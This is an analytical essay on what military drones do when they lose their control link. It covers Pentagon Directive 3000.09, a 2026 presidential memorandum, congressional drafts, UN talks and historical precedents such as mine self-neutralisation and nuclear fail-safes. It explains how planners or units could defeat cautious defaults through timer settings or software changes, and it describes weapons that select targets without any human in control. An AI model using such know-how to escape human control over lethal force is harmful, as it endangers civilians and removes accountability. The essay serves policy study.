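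Manufacturers also choose what a drone does by default when it loses contact, even if the buyer never asks about it. The DeltaQuad drone, for example, continues its planned mission unless the user changes the setting.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. At present, if a program proposes a truck and an operator approves it after a glance, the operator counts as having selected the target. The drone can then lose its link and finish the attack as a semi-autonomous weapon, which does not need senior review. If the department adopted this proposal, reviewers would also have to examine how the software came to propose the truck.

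### Lawyers and testers

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon needs a legal review that considers both US law and the laws of war. For weapons that need senior approval, lawyers do a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding. The services may support only weapons that are consistent with the law, so finding a default unlawful should rule it out. But a review of a weapon can't settle whether each later attack is lawful. A lawyer can accept a ten-minute search for air-defence radars in open country but have no say when a commander later uses the same setting near a town.

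The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees how the Pentagon tests weapons in realistic conditions, approves the operational test plans for major programmes, and judges whether the results give enough confidence in the weapon. However, the director isn't one of the three officials who approve an autonomous weapon, so under the directive those officials could field one despite the director's doubts.

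The 2012 directive required testing of every new or revised "operating state", a condition of the system such as in contact, out of contact or returning. A change to a lost-link default usually creates or alters one. The 2023 version requires tailored tests of a new state only as the director instructs. This may save time on trivial changes, but it makes the director's staff more important. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

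Scharre also noticed that the standard of proof had softened. In 2012 testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, and they now have to "provide sufficient confidence". The newer phrase is more realistic, since no amount of testing can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an inventive enemy, but somebody must decide how much confidence is sufficient. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains no figures. In the earlier example, raising the chance of a wrongful attack from 1.67% to 2% reversed the best default, so the choice of threshold could matter more than anything else in the policy.

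### Commanders, planners and soldiers in the field

Commanders have to use a weapon in line with its design, testing, training and approval. They can choose a tested setting that is more cautious than the approval requires, but they can't authorise a more aggressive one that the approval doesn't cover. They must also make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that needs senior approval without getting it.

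Mission planners usually can't change the policy for lost contact, but they control many of its settings, including the return route, the boundaries and how long the drone waits before its default begins. A planner can defeat a cautious default without changing it by making that wait longer than the attack run, which can let the drone strike before the default begins.

The directive distinguishes between changing a drone's settings in the field and changing what kind of weapon it is. If the manufacturer supplied one setting for returning and another for finishing a selected attack, and testers tried both, a unit that switches between them still has a semi-autonomous weapon. If the unit installs software that lets the drone pick its own targets, it has built a new autonomous weapon, which no officer in the field can approve.

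Enforcing this would be hard. The duty to prevent unauthorised changes rests with the commanders who run US operations across whole regions, and they are unlikely to know if a sergeant used a laptop to change a weapon's software the night before. The directive also requires engineers to be able to reprogram autonomous weapons rapidly. That helps them correct bad behaviour, but without careful access controls it could also help a frustrated unit remove a restriction.

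Manufacturers could lock the default completely, and the directive already calls for suitable protection against tampering. But a complete lock would also stop soldiers from making a drone more cautious, for example after civilians return to a village. A better arrangement would let a unit tighten the limits freely but require a digital key from higher command to loosen them. Armies would still have to protect the keys and get them to units whose communications may be poor.

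It is also unclear who is responsible when an attack goes wrong. The official who spoke to NOTUS said responsibility rests with the human operator and the chain of command. But the operator who lost contact may not have chosen the software, the timer or the default. According to Just Security, it is uncertain whether a commander who approved an attack on a tank formation would be responsible if drones later hunted down the scattered tanks in a way that broke the law. A record of who chose each setting, and when, would make it much easier to decide who is responsible.

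### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It required the secretary of war (the administration's name for the defense secretary) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that.

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version or announced that it has issued one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rewrite restores the 2012 sentence on lost communications or addresses the subject at all. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of the relevant rules may never become public.

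The memorandum gives little guidance on what a weapon should do when its link fails, because its aims then conflict. It requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Nobody can do either for a drone that has lost contact, so this requirement favours stopping. But it also requires AI to be robust, meaning that it keeps performing in varied circumstances, even outside the conditions its designers intended. A drone that goes home when jammed isn't robust in that sense. The general instruction to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment doesn't settle the conflict, since people disagree about which barriers are necessary.

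The first thing to check in the new version is whether a weapon with an autonomous mode still needs senior review. If the Pentagon drops or narrows that rule, a drone that searches for targets after losing contact could go through the ordinary process. The 2012 version had a separate sentence that would have covered such a drone. The Pentagon deleted that sentence in 2023, which made little difference to deliberate search modes because the review rule also covered them, but left US policy dependent on that rule alone.

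Horowitz told NOTUS that he wasn't very worried about the rewrite, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have good reasons to reject a drone that may attack their own troops, but weaker reasons to reject one that works well for them and sometimes hits a civilian lorry far behind enemy lines.

Senator Gallego was less confident. In a letter of 12 June, he asked the defense secretary how the new version would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had studied enemy plans to exploit accidents, and how it would balance speed against enemy manipulation. He also asked what would protect civilians in host countries, whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory, and which staff were working to prevent and respond to civilian harm. He did not mention lost links, though his question on manipulation would cover an enemy who cuts one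 on purpose. He asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter.

### What Congress has proposed

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill. Liang reports that the rules would write the existing review process into law, which would stop the Pentagon from abolishing it by rewriting the directive.

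The draft would also require that:

- operators can supervise a weapon and intervene in or end its attacks;
- each weapon has fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- the weapon sends its controllers adequate monitoring data and keeps records of how it selected targets;
- the Pentagon collects reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The committee's text also requires people to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit that provision to Senator Mark Kelly, while Liang traces most of the text to a bill from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

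Liang lists no rule written specifically for lost links, and the general rules are hard to apply to them. A strict reading of the requirement for supervision and manual control would rule out any weapon that keeps operating without a link, including fire-and-forget missiles the United States has used for decades. The committee can hardly have meant that, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Under a looser reading, the rules would stop applying once the link failed. A single sentence like the one from 2012 would be clearer.

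The reports of failures and near misses might be more useful than the general principles. To work out how often drones attack the wrong target after losing contact, investigators need a count of lost links and a record of what followed. The Pentagon would eventually have that evidence if it recorded every lost link as a possible failure, but if it counted only crashes and deaths, it would miss most of the cases in which a drone carried on and happened to do no harm.

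The House Armed Services Committee's version is much shorter. Under it, the Pentagon must consider many of the same issues when it updates its policy, but can decide the details itself. Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate rules would get through Congress. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. That is a fair objection to writing a particular sensor or confidence score into law, but it applies less well to a rule about who must approve a weapon that searches alone.

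### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and other uncrewed systems in a speech on 30 September, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare and to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and intend to put forward its first commander by 7 January.

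Neither that mission nor the memo's deadlines mention lost-link defaults or Directive 3000.09. For now, the command has no announced role in deciding what a weapon does when it loses contact.

The command could still become important, because Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". Its planners are due to talk to Congress by the end of December about powers over buying weapons. Under the directive, the services design weapons, write doctrine, train operators and send autonomous weapons for senior review. If the command took over those jobs for drones, it would choose most lost-link defaults, subject to the three officials' review. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

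Putting drones under one command could make their defaults more consistent, so soldiers wouldn't have to learn a different response for each model. But a command whose mission is to field weapons quickly and cheaply might treat a cautious default as a defect. Someone outside the command should therefore be able to refuse approval, which is another reason to keep the senior review.

A new purchasing office may have more influence in the short term. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* gives one manager responsibility for a range of uncrewed systems and for autonomy and swarming software. The manager also coordinates with other offices on communications standards and interfaces. If many drones share the same autonomy software, a single decision about its default, including a mistaken one, will apply to all of them.

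### Can a supplier set limits?

In February and March 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, give up contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Hegseth had ordered AI suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against a prominent US technology company.

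The dispute was about the terms for using a general-purpose AI model, which is very different from a drone's autopilot. Nobody has suggested that Claude was deciding what drones did after losing contact. The restriction also still allowed many military uses. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran.

The dispute shows how little protection a contract offers when the customer is a government that strongly objects to its terms. A supplier can refuse to sell, but the Pentagon can punish it and buy from someone else. The June memorandum makes switching suppliers easier by telling agencies to bring in AI models from several companies. It also tells them to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, a provision that the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s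 National Security AI Memo Gets Right* singles out as notable. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. A manufacturer therefore couldn't sell a drone and keep a remote switch for turning off a search mode it disliked.

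There is a good argument for that rule. SpaceX's limits on Starlink service affected both armies in Ukraine, and no commander wants a company to decide during a battle whether a weapon will work. Elected governments also answer to voters for how they use force, while companies answer mainly to their owners. But a manufacturer often knows best where its software fails. If it advises against attacking without a link because its recognition model confuses buses with troop carriers, the Pentagon should treat that as safety information, even when it is written as a restriction.

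Suppliers have more influence over the product itself. A company can sell a drone without a search mode, or one that needs an operator's confirmation before every attack. As long as the government knows what it is buying, this doesn't seem to conflict with the memorandum's ban on outside interference. The restriction will last only until the Pentagon pays for a modification or finds a competitor that sells a drone without it. After that, the only US limits on searching drones are those set by officials and Congress.

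### Other countries

Governments have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so comparisons between their policies are rough. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires human involvement appropriate to the situation in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. That involvement can be live supervision or limits set beforehand. A British drone could therefore carry on with its mission after losing its link if its operators had set limits that officials considered suitable.

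China has said at the United Nations talks that it would ban a narrow class of weapons that combine several features, one of which is that nobody can stop them once they have started. A drone that disarms itself ten minutes after losing contact might fall outside that class, even if it chose targets freely until then. China's position is also weak evidence of which defaults its armed forces use.

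For Russia and Israel, the weapons are better evidence than public statements. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U drone, Russian commanders have already accepted a mode in which the weapon searches for targets on its own. Israel accepted such a mode more than 30 years ago with the Harpy, for the narrow purpose of hunting radars. Neither example shows who has to approve the mode or whether a unit can switch it off.

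The White House memorandum says that America's competitors use autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight, but it gives no evidence and names no country. The V2U supports the claim about Russia. A Russian officer could reply that US policy also permits weapons that search without an operator, and that the Pentagon won't say whether it has approved any.

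## Can restraint survive competition between armed forces?

Two armies may both prefer that drones stop when they lose contact, yet both end up using drones that carry on. If weapons that carry on win battles, an army that holds back will either lose or copy its rival. An agreement would help only if each side could check that the other was keeping it. That would be hard because a drone's response to losing contact is a software setting that a technician can change overnight.

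This kind of reasoning already affects budgets. *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes a request for $54.6 billion for a Pentagon group that began with $225 million, and warns that the United States could otherwise be left with an expensive crewed fleet in an age of intelligent swarms. The United States cited the need to stay ahead of China and Russia when it declined to join 156 countries in backing a UN resolution that expressed concern about an autonomous arms race.

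### The logic of the race

Suppose two armies each choose one default for all their drones. The table gives invented scores for your army.

| | Rival's drones stop | Rival's drones carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Your drones stop | 3 | 1 |
| Your drones carry on | 4 | 2 |

An army scores one point more if its weapons carry on after losing contact, whatever its rival does. Both armies therefore carry on and score 2 each, although each would score 3 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

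Rivals who face each other for years can sometimes maintain restraint, because each can threaten to abandon it for good after catching the other cheating. Let *c* be the chance that the rivalry continues from one month to the next. With the scores above, cheating doesn't pay if the monthly chance of being caught is at least (1 − *c*)/*c*. If *c* is 90%, an 11% chance of being caught is enough, but if *c* is 60%, the chance has to be 67%. Restraint is therefore easier to maintain in a long standoff than in a war that one side expects to win or lose within weeks.

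The scores also leave out the harm that carrying on does to the army that chooses it. If friendly fire, wasted drones and angry allies take two points off each score in the bottom row, the row becomes 2 and 0. Stopping is then better whatever the rival does, and neither army needs a treaty or an inspector. Much of the disagreement about restraint is about how large this harm is.

### Competition in Ukraine

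The war in Ukraine supports the pessimists on one point, because mission completion has largely replaced the cautious default when an operator has already selected a target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, told Business Insider in August 2026 that many Ukrainian drones can lock on to a target and finish the attack without a signal, according to 24 Канал. The Hornet drone needs this ability even without jamming, because a sharp turn or steep dive can interrupt its Starlink connection.

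Searching for new targets has spread much less. Zhluktenko says an operator still makes the final choice of target. According to activists cited by the Associated Press, drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few cases but have not been widely deployed. Ukraine officially still has people choose the targets, even after almost five years of fighting for its survival.

Ukraine may be keeping people in charge of choosing targets for reasons other than restraint. Recognition software has been unreliable, and fibre-optic cable has given both Ukraine and Russia another way to beat jamming. If Ukraine keeps people in charge mainly because they choose targets better, the limit will last only until software can choose as well as they do. Nobody will know how strong the restraint is until drones that search for their own targets work as well as piloted ones and an army still declines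 to use them.

Russia may already have gone further. Besides the V2U, there were reports in July 2026 of a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing strike drone, found without a control antenna. The antenna could have broken off or been somewhere the finder didn't look. If the reports are accurate and the drone was launched without one, no operator could have steered it by radio or recalled it, but it could have flown to fixed coordinates, as many long-range drones do, rather than choosing its own target. Investigators would need the drone's software and any stored list of targets to settle the matter. Even then, one drone might be an experiment or an improvised repair.

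Competition can also spread designs that keep people in control, as it did with fibre-optic drones. Armies copy whatever defeats the jammer.

### Can a rival check the setting?

Nuclear inspectors could often rely on physical measurements. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Experts on both sides could check such a measurement against an objective standard, but Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI systems.

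A lost-link default is simpler than most AI, and an inspector could in principle compare a drone's software with an agreed version. But few armies would let a rival examine the code of a working weapon, and the owner could load a different version after the inspector left. An inspector who examined only the hardware could identify a drone that can't obey a recall because it has no receiver, but couldn't tell whether a drone with a receiver would respond to losing its signal.

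An army can't keep the default of a widely used drone secret for long, so fighting reveals much more than inspection would. The monthly chance of being caught would probably be far above the 11% in the example. The pessimistic argument is therefore weaker than it looks for cheap drones in a long war, and strongest for weapons that an army stores for the first hours of a new war.

### Reasons to hold back without a treaty

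A drone searching for targets near the front is a danger to its own side. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks and armoured carriers, and each has captured vehicles from the other. Recognising a tank as a T-72 therefore doesn't establish which side is using it. An army can keep its vehicles out of a search area for an hour, but this gets harder when units are moving or have themselves lost contact with headquarters.

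Searching can also waste weapons, because battlefields fill up with burnt-out vehicles and decoys, and a drone that can't tell them from working tanks will attack them. If seven of the ten tank-shaped objects in an area are wrecks or dummies, such a drone will be wasted seven times in ten. Better software will reduce this waste, but a captured tank will still look like any other working tank.

Commanders also dislike weapons whose targets they can't predict. Pentagon leaders refused to field the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System for that reason. The US Navy withdrew the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile in the 1990s without ever firing one in combat, although it also had much less need for the missile once the Soviet fleet was no longer a serious threat.

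Allies can attach conditions to the weapons they supply. Before the United States sent cluster munitions in July 2023, Ukraine promised in writing not to fire them in populated urban areas and to record where it used them. A drone supplier could ask for similar limits on searching for targets after contact is lost. Such conditions bind only an army that needs the supplier, and Russia's suppliers are not known to have asked for any.

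These self-interested reasons for restraint all weaken far behind enemy lines. There are no friendly troops there, wrecks are fewer, and the people most at risk are enemy civilians. An army that cares about those civilians will still hold back, but self-interest won't make a ruthless army do so.

### Mines that had to become harmless

The closest legal precedent is Hague Convention VIII of 1907. Drifting mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 had kept sinking ships after the peace, and China told the Hague conference that they had killed five to six hundred of its citizens. Article 1 of the convention in effect set a lost-link default. An unanchored contact mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it "ceases to control" it. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes once they had missed.

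The one-hour limit on unanchored mines was a compromise. Britain had wanted to ban them, but a retreating fleet could use them to slow its pursuers, and an hour was long enough for that. The rule preserved the mines' main military use and removed most of the danger to ships that passed later.

The convention had large gaps. Article 6 let states that lacked suitable mines keep using old ones, and set no deadline for converting them beyond "as soon as possible". Under Article 7, the convention applied only if every country in a war had joined. Russia had not, so it did not formally bind anyone in the First World War. The two sides laid well over 200,000 mines in that war, most of them anchored. Many broke loose, stayed live and washed ashore, some in neutral countries.

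Anchored mines that break loose are still a danger, although the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines requires them to become harmless. In March 2022, Turkey and Romania had to destroy mines drifting in the Black Sea, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other for them. Mines designed to float freely have been much rarer, but the treaty may be only part of the reason, because such mines also threaten the fleet that releases them.

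Under the 1996 version of Protocol II, on landmines, to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), no more than 10% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. These mines must also have a backup that deactivates them, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. States could put off compliance for up to nine years, and China and Pakistan were among those that did. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

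Earlier experience suggests that armies should distrust figures from tests. US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War and expected about one in 10,000 to fail, which would have left about a dozen. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that a clearance contractor had found almost 2,000 unexploded ones in one sector of Kuwait. That failure rate of at least 1.7% would have met the later standard, which allowed up to 10% to fail to self-destruct, but it was more than 150 times the rate expected from tests.

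Compliance with the protocol is mixed. When the United States agreed to give Ukraine anti-personnel mines in November 2024, it chose types that stop working when their batteries run down. Russia, which has joined the protocol, has scattered self-destructing mines in Ukraine. It has also hand-laid huge numbers of mines that stay live indefinitely, many of them outside the marked and guarded areas the protocol requires for such mines.

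The stricter 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines completely, has lost members under the threat of war. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. All five remain bound by the 1996 protocol, which requires scattered mines to destroy themselves. Governments that expect to fight seem more willing to limit how long a weapon stays dangerous than to give it up.

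### The submarine rules

The London Protocol of 1936 took away the submarine's main advantage by requiring it to treat merchant ships as surface warships had to. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. The ship's own lifeboats did not count as a place of safety in most weather.

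More than 40 states had accepted the rule by 1939, including Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States. On 3 September 1939, hours after Britain entered the war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than 100 people. The captain had apparently mistaken it for an armed ship, and German orders still required submarines to follow the rule. Within months Germany had largely abandoned it in the waters around Britain. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

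A submarine is dangerous because it is hidden, but to obey the rule it had to surface, where a merchant ship with one gun could sink it. It also had no room for the people the rule required it to rescue. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made surfacing even more dangerous. Each side could then say that the other had made the rule unworkable.

Punishment after the war was weak as well. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the submarine rules, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because the American admiral Chester Nimitz had testified that US submarines did the same in the Pacific.

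A rule that every drone must turn back when jammed would have much the same weakness, at least where jamming is constant. The defender could make the rule a greater handicap for the attacker by buying more jammers, as Britain did by arming its merchant ships.

### When nuclear forces lose contact

Nuclear forces also had to decide what to do if an order never came. In the 1950s the United States adopted a fail-safe rule that sent bombers home unless they received a confirmed order. It did so without a treaty, and Moscow had no way to check that the rule was being followed. The rule did little to reassure the Soviet Union, whose foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained in April 1958 that the flights could start a war by accident. American leaders kept the rule because they feared the same accident. They could also accept the risk that a real order might not get through, because a bomber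 that turned back could fly again and other weapons would still have struck.

Britain leaves more to its submarine crews when they lose contact. Each prime minister writes identical letters to the commanders of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles. A commander opens the letter only after losing contact with Britain and finding strong signs that an attack has destroyed its government. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, joining an ally's forces and leaving the decision to the commander. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office.

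The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", which came into service in 1985. Former Soviet officers have described how it was meant to work:

1. Leaders switched it on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether it could still reach the military high command.
4. If explosions had occurred and the high command was silent, authority passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
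5. If those officers decided to act, they would launch rockets that broadcast the order to fire to the surviving missiles.

Soviet designers reportedly considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, their nuclear retaliation system, and the leadership rejected it. Perimeter may even have encouraged caution, because leaders who knew their forces could retaliate even if they themselves were killed had less need to fire on an uncertain warning.

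Silence alone does not lead to an attack in any of these arrangements. The American bombers went home, while in the British and Soviet arrangements the decision passed to people who could weigh other evidence. A drone has no crew to make that decision. If its designers want the caution of the British or Soviet systems, they have to make the weapon require several independent signs before it may act, and accept that no person will judge those signs.

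### What the UN talks have agreed

The Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons under the CCW adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report describes an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal effect, without intervention by a human operator.

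Shortly before the group adopted the report, its chair explained how to read this description, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The chair distinguished a group of targets that attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system picks its own. On that reading, the description covers a drone that can search for targets but not one that can only finish an attack on a selected target. US policy draws a similar line.

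The chair added that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing", whatever its purpose. A drone with a search mode for lost links would therefore count even while its link is working. It is less clear whether a drone counts if it needs only a software update to start searching.

In the EJIL: Talk! article, Aurel Sari points out that the combination of sensors and computers contributing to an attack can change from moment to moment in a network. A lost link is an extreme case, because it leaves the drone with only what it carries.

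Governments weakened the text in the last week. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, lists provisions from the June draft that the final report lacks. Three of them matter for lost links:

- a ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack;
- a rule that a weapon's targets and mission settings must not change substantially without human action or approval;
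- a limit on how many attacks a weapon may make by itself.

The ICRC had called the ban essential in late August, just before the group's final session. Israel objected that the law requires only a reasonable effort to estimate harm from the information available, and the United States said another provision already covered the point. Austria replied that the ban had long been in the draft without objection. The rule on mission settings would have been the most useful for lost links, since it could have stopped a weapon from switching to new targets once contact was lost.

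Delegations also disagreed over word order. The June draft required "human judgement and control", while the final report has "control and human judgement". Supporters of the older phrase, such as Portugal and Pakistan, worried that the new one would allow control by a machine with no person involved. Pakistan had earlier defined human control to include the ability to stop an attack in progress, which no one can do once the link is lost. Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

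Even if the deactivation clause in the December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft survived the final negotiations unchanged, a weapon could search for hours after losing contact, then destroy itself, and still comply. The group's report also creates no legal duties. The US-led political declaration on military AI of 2023 calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but an operator without a link can't send that order. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, though not Russia or China, and it isn't binding.

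The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting in September at which Russia saw no convincing case for new limits and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations at the review conference in November.

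The conference agreed on 21 November only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, the Associated Press reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that people could also see it negatively. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to secure a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a treaty.

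Willing states could negotiate a treaty in a separate forum, as they did for the Ottawa Convention. They would get a stronger treaty sooner, but without the countries most likely to use weapons that search for their own targets in a large war. Recent withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention suggest that some members would leave the new treaty if they felt threatened.

### Agreements about incidents

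Rivals who won't limit their weapons may still agree on how to avoid accidents. Fujimoto and Benz explain that confidence-building measures reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed cuts. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Their model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of collisions and near misses between their navies. It banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and set up signals and regular meetings between naval officers, without requiring either navy to give up ships or accept inspections.

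A similar agreement could cover lost links without mentioning attack software. Each side might promise that a patrol drone that loses contact will climb to a set height, turn away from the other side's ships and send a recognised signal. Civil aviation already has such a signal. In US airspace, an uncrewed aircraft can transmit transponder code 7400 to tell controllers that it has lost its link. A navy could also use a hotline to report that it had lost contact with a drone and when the drone's permission to attack would expire.

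Such a warning is more useful than a later apology, because the other side can watch whether the drone does what its owner predicted. After 20 drones have turned away as promised, the next one will cause less alarm. A government planning an attack could send a false warning, but this would work only once or twice before nobody believed warnings sent over the hotline.

The proposed incidents agreement fits peacetime patrols and the early stages of a crisis. In war, a drone that announced it was cut off would invite attack, and armies have good reasons to keep return routes secret. The agreement also would not stop either side from switching its drones to a mission-completion default when fighting began. It could still prevent a drone that has lost contact from starting the fighting, a more modest aim that both sides share.

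### What the lasting restraints have in common

The restraints that lasted protected the people who accepted them. A drifting mine could sink the ship that laid it, and a bomber that flew on by mistake could bring nuclear retaliation on its own country. These restraints also left the weapons useful. A fleet could still drop mines in front of its pursuers, and scattered mines could still block a road for days. The submarine rule, by contrast, mainly protected the enemy's sailors and passengers, and submarines that obeyed it gave up the concealment that made them worth building.

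Verification mattered less than pessimists assume. The Soviet Union could not check the fail-safe rule, and nobody inspects the batteries in scattered mines before an army uses them. The submarine rule collapsed even though everyone could see the sinkings, which only gave each side a reason to retaliate.

Lost-link defaults share these features to different degrees. A rule that every drone must stop at once resembles the submarine rule wherever jamming is heavy, and armies in Ukraine have dropped it for targets that an operator has selected. A ban on searching for targets after a lost link is more likely to last near the front, where a searching drone threatens its own side, than deep in enemy territory. The rule most like the Hague convention's hour would let a weapon finish an attack on a selected target within a short time, then require it to leave or disarm itself. The attacker would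 lose little by following this rule, and its own troops would be safer when they advance over the same ground.

The mine rules were harder to bypass than a software setting, because a mine's timer or battery is part of the weapon and a soldier under pressure can't easily remove it from thousands of mines. Manufacturers could copy this by fitting drones with a separate timer that cuts power to the warhead's fuse a fixed time after the last valid signal, whatever the autopilot does. Most small battery-powered drones are already limited by flight times of less than an hour. The need is greatest for loitering munitions that can search for many hours, and those are expensive enough that a timer would add little to the price.
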